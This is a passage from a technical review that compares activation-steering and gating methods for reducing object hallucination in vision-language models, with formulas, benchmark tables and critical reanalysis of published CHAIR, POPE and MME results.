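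Farina and colleagues conclude that steering is best seen as a way to control the balance between missed disease and false alarms, because clinics need different balances. Their study, like the X-ray report study, used the setting with the highest F1 rather than a strength chosen for a particular clinic.

A standard rule from medical decision-making gives the threshold directly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, state it as:

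p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold, p*, which depends on the harm of treating a healthy patient and the benefit of treating a sick one. The same rule applies to rejecting statements that may be false. If accepting a falsehood is 5.3 times as harmful as rejecting a truth, the model should reject a statement once the probability that it is false exceeds 1 / (1 + 5.3), or 16 percent. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, so the threshold still needs checking on real examples.

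Stating the seriousness of each kind of error in the prompt is not a reliable substitute. Liu, Ding and colleagues gave four text-only models the records of 768 patients and asked them to rate each patient's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompts used three wordings and 11 settings for how serious one error was relative to the other. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording gave answers that shifted correctly when either kind of error was made more serious.

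For captions, where no single threshold exists, a developer can calculate the total cost at each strength in a sweep:

C(α) = Σ_k c_k · n_k(α)

Here n_k is the number of errors of type k in a realistic sample and c_k is the harm one such error does. Missed objects and unnecessary "Uncertain" answers need their own terms, or the calculation will favour a model that outputs very little. The developer would pick the strength with the lowest total among those that stay within the capability limits.

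The harm assigned to each kind of error is a judgement, so the calculation should cover a range of plausible values. If the same strength is best whether a misread medicine label is 20 or 200 times as harmful as a wrong colour, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the best strength changes within that range, the people responsible for the application need to agree on a figure before anyone can choose α.

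## Intervene only on the inputs and words that need it

A fixed edit reduces general capability partly because it applies to every answer, including those that were already right. It adds the same shift αd to the activation for "the" as to the activation for an invented chair. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang and colleagues fed the unmodified model's response back token by token and recorded how steering changed each token's probability. Fixed steering changed the probabilities of many background words and some correctly named objects. When they used AMBER's annotations to apply a strong shift only to object words, most of the changes to other words disappeared. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which words are wrong.

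They also measured how much each token depends on the image:

Δ_t = log p(token, with image) − log p(token, without image)

Most tokens had a Δ_t near zero, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total. The published settings don't quite match this. In those settings, the least image-dependent 5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's tokens are those with |Δ_t| up to 0.435. Taken literally, this cutoff would mean that the image changes the probability of each of the other 95 percent by a factor of more than 1.5. Still, a word such as "of" plausibly depends mostly on grammar.

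### DMAS picks a vector by the meaning of the question

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* replaces the single vector with a small database. The method, DMAS, sorts questions from AMBER and SEED, another benchmark, into four clusters by meaning. For each cluster i it stores a vector D_i, computed from right and wrong answers, and a key, the average embedding of the cluster's questions. For a new question T with embedding E(T), it picks the closest key:

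î = argmax_i cos(E(T), key_i)

It then adds α·D_î to the attention heads where that vector is largest. A second vector, meant to strengthen perception and multiplied by β, is the same for every question.

DMAS chooses a vector based only on the text, so "Is there a chair in the image?" gets the same vector whether or not the photo shows a chair. CHAIR tests usually use the same request for every image, so DMAS would use the same vector for every caption. Its caption results are therefore little evidence of whether choosing by meaning helps.

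The paper's main claims are a gain of 94.66 points on MME and a 20.2 percent reduction on CHAIR, both for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MME total covers only the four hallucination subtasks:

| MME subtask | Unmodified, main table | Unmodified, greedy decoding | DMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 175.67 | 190.00 | 195.00 |
| Count | 124.67 | 153.33 | 158.33 |
| Position | 114.00 | 113.33 | 133.33 |
| Colour | 151.00 | 148.33 | 173.33 |
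| Total | 565.33 | 604.99 | 659.99 |

The gain therefore isn't evidence about the other ten subtasks. It also depends on a low baseline. DMAS's score comes from greedy decoding, and its gain over the unmodified model, also decoded greedily, is 55 points. In the same comparison, the gain in counting shrinks from 33.7 points to 5.

CHAIR_S fell by 20.2 percentage points, from 51.0 to 30.8 percent, a relative reduction of 40 percent. CHAIR_I fell from 15.2 to 11.4 percent. The paper reports neither recall nor caption length. Under the constant-rate formula used earlier, these scores would fit captions with about 30 percent fewer object mentions, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. The gains are smaller on newer models, with CHAIR_S falling from 47.4 to 43.2 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4 to 26.4 percent on InternVL3.

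The capability results are positive but uneven:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 38.9 → 39.3 | 32.9 → 34.4 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 52.75 → 62.27 | 46.41 → 48.04 |
| ViQuAE (facts about named people and places) | 43.38 → 56.00 | 50.09 → 54.08 |

LLaVA-1.5's gain on MM-Vet amounts to about one question. The 12.6-point rise on ViQuAE is harder to explain, because four stored vectors cannot contain facts about thousands of people and places. The vectors may make the model better at expressing facts it learned in training, or at answering in the expected format.

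### L2S predicts a vector for each input

L2S (Learn-to-Steer) uses the image as well as the question. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, first compute an ideal vector for each training input X, by running LLaVA-1.5 with the right and the wrong answer attached:

z_X = h(X, right answer) − h(X, wrong answer)

Nobody knows the right answer at test time, so a small network g learns to predict z_X from h_X, the activation at the last token of the question. Training minimises ‖z_X − g(h_X)‖². While the model answers, L2S changes the activation of every generated token at layer 14:

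h′ = h + α·g(h_X)

The vector varies between inputs but stays the same throughout an answer. The table gives accuracy on POPE, in percent. The ideal vectors in the last column use the right answer, so their accuracy indicates how well a perfect predictor could do.

| POPE questions | Unmodified | Random direction | Average vector | L2S | Ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
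| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The fixed average vector did worse than no steering on all three sets. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects in the questions, but the test's yes-or-no format may be a simpler explanation. z_X points from "no" to "yes" when the object is present and from "yes" to "no" when it is absent. In a balanced set, these opposite directions largely cancel, so the average has little useful content.

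The published F1 scores add no information to these accuracies. Nearly all of them equal 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, which is the result of setting precision to 100 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether L2S moved answers towards "yes" or "no".

The effect on captions was much smaller. CHAIR_S fell from 52.8 to 51.8 percent, or five captions out of 500, and CHAIR_I fell from 17.3 to 16.1 percent (the paper's table appears to have the two labels swapped). Recall rose from 71.2 to 73.5 percent, and length hardly changed. When Gemini compared each pair of captions for relevance and structure, it chose the steered one 64 percent of the time. This suggests that steering did not make the descriptions worse, but the comparison did not test reading, counting or reasoning.

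A related method, *AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), keeps a fixed vector and predicts only a correction to it. It adds α·(d + G(z)) to selected attention heads, where d is the fixed vector, z is the head's current output and G is a one-layer network that predicts the correction. Because the correction is a separate term, the fixed vector is easy to test alone, and the comparison of fixed and selective edits below includes those results.

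### TLVS sets the strength for each token

TLVS (Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the direction fixed and changes the strength at every step. It runs the model with and without the image and measures how far the two next-token distributions differ:

VS_t = KL(P_with image ‖ P_without image)

It subtracts the mean μ of this score on calibration data, divides by the standard deviation σ, and converts the result to a strength:

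g_t = sigmoid(((VS_t − μ)/σ − b) / s)

λ_t = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min)·g_t

The published settings are μ = 0.0913, σ = 0.293, b = 2.25, s = 1, λ_min = 0 and λ_max = 1.5. They give these strengths before any cap:

| VS_t | Gate g_t | Strength λ_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.39 |

Even for a token that does not depend on the image at all, the gate leaves the edit at 7 percent of its maximum strength in each of the 30 layers that TLVS changes in LLaVA-1.5. An optional cap also lowers the strength when the model is confident.

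On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 46.0 to 31.2 percent while recall rose from 78.9 to 82.2. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 24.0 to 12.0 percent, but recall also fell, from 86.7 to 83.9. Average POPE accuracy rose by 4.7 points on LLaVA and 0.4 on Qwen. All five benchmarks in the study target hallucination, so its main evidence on general capability comes from recall and AMBER's Cover score. Running the model a second time without the image roughly doubled the time per token, from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

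A word can be at risk of hallucination even when it depends little on the image. If the model would write "chair" after "table" whatever the photo shows, the two distributions are nearly equal and VS_t is small, so TLVS barely acts on an error that comes purely from learned word associations. The gate did better on average than this example would lead one to expect, because invented objects that remained in the captions had received stronger steering than correctly named ones. But those objects remained despite strong steering at the right place.

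### CAI acts when the model is uncertain

Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI) is a different method from the CAI whose MME scores appeared earlier. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, use two conditions to decide when it acts. At layer l, they convert the current activation into next-token probabilities p and compute the entropy, which is high when several tokens are likely. The gate opens for the next layer if:

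−Σ p log p > γ and l > l_s

In a sweep on POPE questions, the best settings were γ = 0.1 and l_s = 27, so the method acts only in the last few of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. When the gate is open, CAI raises the raw attention score A_i of each image token i:

A_i′ = A_i + |A_i|·w_i, with w_i = sigmoid(cos(v_i, h⁰))

Here v_i is the vector of that image patch and h⁰ is the current token's activation at the lowest layer. The weights are meant to single out the relevant part of the picture. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so w_i can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, and even the least relevant patch gets a substantial increase.

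The full method adds contrastive decoding against a run without the image. The next table separates the two parts on LLaVA-1.5. PAI is an always-on method that raises attention to all image tokens. The POPE column shows average accuracy on images from A-OKVQA.

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | POPE (%) | MME, four subtasks | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56.6 | 74.81 | 588.33 | 1.00× |
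| PAI, attention only | 54.8 | 74.57 | 581.66 | 1.02× |
| CAI, attention only | 43.6 | 77.13 | 608.33 | 1.03× |
| PAI, full | 54.0 | 75.77 | 603.33 | 1.38× |
| CAI, full | 39.6 | 83.67 | 660.00 | 1.47× |

The gated attention edit accounts for 13.0 of the 17.0 points gained on captions, but only 2.3 of 8.9 on POPE and 20 of 72 on MME, so Lei and colleagues' conclusion that it provides most of the benefit holds only for captions. The benefit also varies between models. On InstructBLIP, at the same limit of 128 tokens, the full method lowered CHAIR_S only from 54.2 to 52.8 percent. Qwen-VL's MME total rose from 638 to 675. The study has no result on abilities unrelated to hallucination, because Lei and colleagues present MME as a test of general visual reasoning but report only its four hallucination subtasks.

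*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* combines uncertainty with a second signal. Its method, EGDR, adds a fixed direction v when the activation h points too far away from it:

−cos(h, v) > τ − w·ê·|τ|

ê runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the entropy at the previous step, so the gate opens more easily when the model is uncertain. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 53.0 percent without steering, 32.0 with a constant threshold and 29.0 with EGDR. CHAIR_I fell only from 15.3 percent without steering to 13.6 with EGDR. Under the constant-rate formula, these figures imply that EGDR's captions contain about half as many object mentions. The formula is rough, since it also implies an 18 percent drop for TLVS, whose recall rose. But it is less likely to be wrong by enough to account for a halving, so EGDR's captions need to be scored for recall as well.

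The paper describes POPE, MME and MM-Vet scores as effectively unchanged. The POPE and MME scores provide little evidence about the entropy rule, because EGDR and the constant threshold treat one-word answers identically. The rule uses the previous step, and the first word of an answer has none.

### How many sound tokens a gate disturbs

A gate is a detector, so it can miss tokens that need help and fire on tokens that don't. For N tokens, let p be the share at risk of hallucination, H the hit rate (the share of risky tokens on which the gate opens) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of sound tokens on which it opens). Then:

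risky tokens steered = H·p·N

sound tokens disturbed = F·(1 − p)·N

Suppose a set of captions has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them at risk.

| Gate | Risky tokens steered | Sound tokens disturbed | Share of edits on sound tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 20 | 980 | 98% |
| H = 80%, F = 20% | 16 | 196 | 92% |
| H = 80%, F = 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| H = 80%, F = 1% | 16 | 10 | 38% |

More than nine in ten of the second gate's edits fall on tokens that were fine, even though the gate sounds accurate. Risky tokens are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

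A false-alarm rate of 20 percent is realistic. EGDR sets its basic threshold τ so that about 20 percent of activations behind correct answers exceed it. On captions, where uncertainty lowers the threshold, the gate opened on 58 percent of tokens, which would be 580 tokens in the example. Even if these included all 20 risky tokens, the gate would disturb 560 sound tokens, or 57 percent of all the sound ones.

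Whether this matters depends on what the edit does to each kind of token. Let r be the chance that steering corrects a risky token and c the chance that it spoils a sound one. The gate does more good than harm if:

H·p·r > F·(1 − p)·c

With r = 50 percent, the second gate corrects 8 tokens, so it can spoil up to 8 of 196, or 4.1 percent, without adding errors overall. The always-on edit corrects 10, so its limit is 10 of 980, or 1.0 percent. The ratio between these limits is H/F, which is 4 here. For EGDR on captions, it would be at most about 1.75.

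These calculations assume that r and c are the same for every gate, which is unlikely. An entropy gate opens where two or more words are close in probability, which is where a small intervention most easily changes the word. Some of these changes are harmless, such as "couch" to "sofa", but others introduce errors, such as "three" to "two". The correct tokens that an entropy gate disturbs may therefore be easier than average to make wrong.

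The correction rate r can also be zero. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven text-only models, at six strengths each, along directions that a hallucination classifier had learned. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single hallucinated answer. The test edited one token position at one layer, so other edits might work better, but a gate's hit rate does not measure how many errors the edit will correct.

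### The confident hallucination

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, not whether that word is correct. If a photo shows a sofa and the model assigns 50 percent probability each to "sofa" and "couch", the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and CAI's gate opens, although both words are correct. If the model assigns 99 percent to "plane", which is not in the photo, and the remaining 1 percent to one other word, the entropy is 0.056 and the gate stays closed.

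Lei and colleagues show a real case of this kind. LLaVA-1.5 described a plane that was not in the photo, but the entropy stayed below the threshold in several layers, so CAI did not act. They regard this as a limit of any gate based on uncertainty. Lowering γ would catch some of these errors but would also open the gate on more correct tokens. At γ = 0.1, with two candidate words, the gate already opens when the leading word's probability falls below about 98 percent.

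These missed errors may include naming an object because it usually appears with another, since a stronger association is likely to make the model more confident. TLVS could miss the same errors, because VS_t is near zero when the model is as confident in "plane" without the image as with it. TLVS's confidence cap would weaken the edit further.

Other signals may do better. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) tested several ways of distinguishing hallucinated object words from correct ones in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 1,000 COCO images. A measure based on attention to different parts of the image generally separated them better than next-token entropy did. This is evidence only about detection, and a measure tested on object words might still flag other words.

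Cheng and colleagues' method doesn't require the model to be uncertain, because the text and image parts of an attention head can conflict even when the model is 99 percent sure. But the method isn't meant to correct errors that both parts support. If the image encoder mistakes a bird for a plane and the text also suggests a plane, there is no conflict to detect.

Lei and colleagues suggest contrastive decoding as a safeguard, but it also acts on tokens the model is confident about. For example, it can lower the score of the word "plane" if the model would have written it without the image too. Because it is always on, it risks damaging correct answers, which the gate was meant to prevent.

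### Comparisons with always-on edits

Selective editing is worthwhile if it preserves more ability than a fixed edit that removes the same amount of hallucination. TLVS and AFTER come closest to testing this, because both run their own vectors with and without the adaptive part. The table reports invented objects (CHAIR) and coverage (Cover) on AMBER's description task. Each cell lists percentages for the unmodified model, the fixed edit and the adaptive edit, in that order.

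| Method and model | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| TLVS, LLaVA-1.5 | 12.0 / 4.1 / 3.8 | 50.3 / 44.5 / 51.8 |
| TLVS, Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 / 4.2 / 3.8 | 51.6 / 48.9 / 51.2 |
| AFTER, LLaVA-1.5 | 6.9 / 5.2 / 4.5 | 48.9 / 48.6 / 48.7 |
| AFTER, InstructBLIP | 7.4 / 5.8 / 5.2 | 53.5 / 53.7 / 53.6 |
| AFTER, Shikra | 10.9 / 7.9 / 6.9 | 50.7 / 50.6 / 50.4 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the fixed and adaptive versions of TLVS have nearly the same CHAIR, but the adaptive version covers 7.3 points more of the annotated objects. This is the best evidence here that adapting the intervention strength preserves coverage. The unmodified model's CHAIR of 12.0 is well above the 7.8 reported in the original AMBER paper, so the overall reduction in CHAIR may look larger than it is, but the comparison between the two versions does not depend on that baseline.

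AFTER's fixed vector alone lost almost no coverage, so the adaptive part had little to recover, but it did reduce hallucination further. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of responses with any invented object fell from 31.6 to 22.3 percent with the fixed vector alone and to 20.5 percent with the full method. A fixed edit therefore need not reduce coverage, and the loss in TLVS may come from its particular vectors, strength or layers. For abilities beyond description, Wang and colleagues report that the full method raised the combined score on MME's other subtasks by an average of 130.7 points across three models, but they do not report the fixed vector's effect separately.

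The remaining comparisons are not at equal hallucination reduction:

- **DMAS** merged its four vectors into a single fixed one and compared the two versions on the four MME subtasks. The fixed version gained less, and on Qwen-VL it lowered the position score below the unmodified model's. Both scores measure hallucination, so the test does not show which version preserves more ability.
- **L2S** beat its fixed average vector on POPE, but the average vector did not reduce errors at all, so there was no equal reduction to compare.
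- **CAI** beat PAI at a setting where PAI hardly worked. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, with longer captions, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 52.8 to 39.1 percent with almost no loss of recall, so a stronger always-on baseline was available.
- **EGDR** matched the number of edits instead. With a constant threshold that also fired on 58 percent of tokens, CHAIR_S was 30.5 percent, compared with 29.0 for EGDR. The published CHAIR_S scores are all multiples of 0.5, which fits a test of 200 captions, so the difference would be three captions.

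None of these comparisons tests both versions at a range of strengths, so the selective edit may be better, or its strength may just be better chosen. For example, a weaker fixed edit might have kept more of TLVS's coverage but resulted in a few more invented objects.
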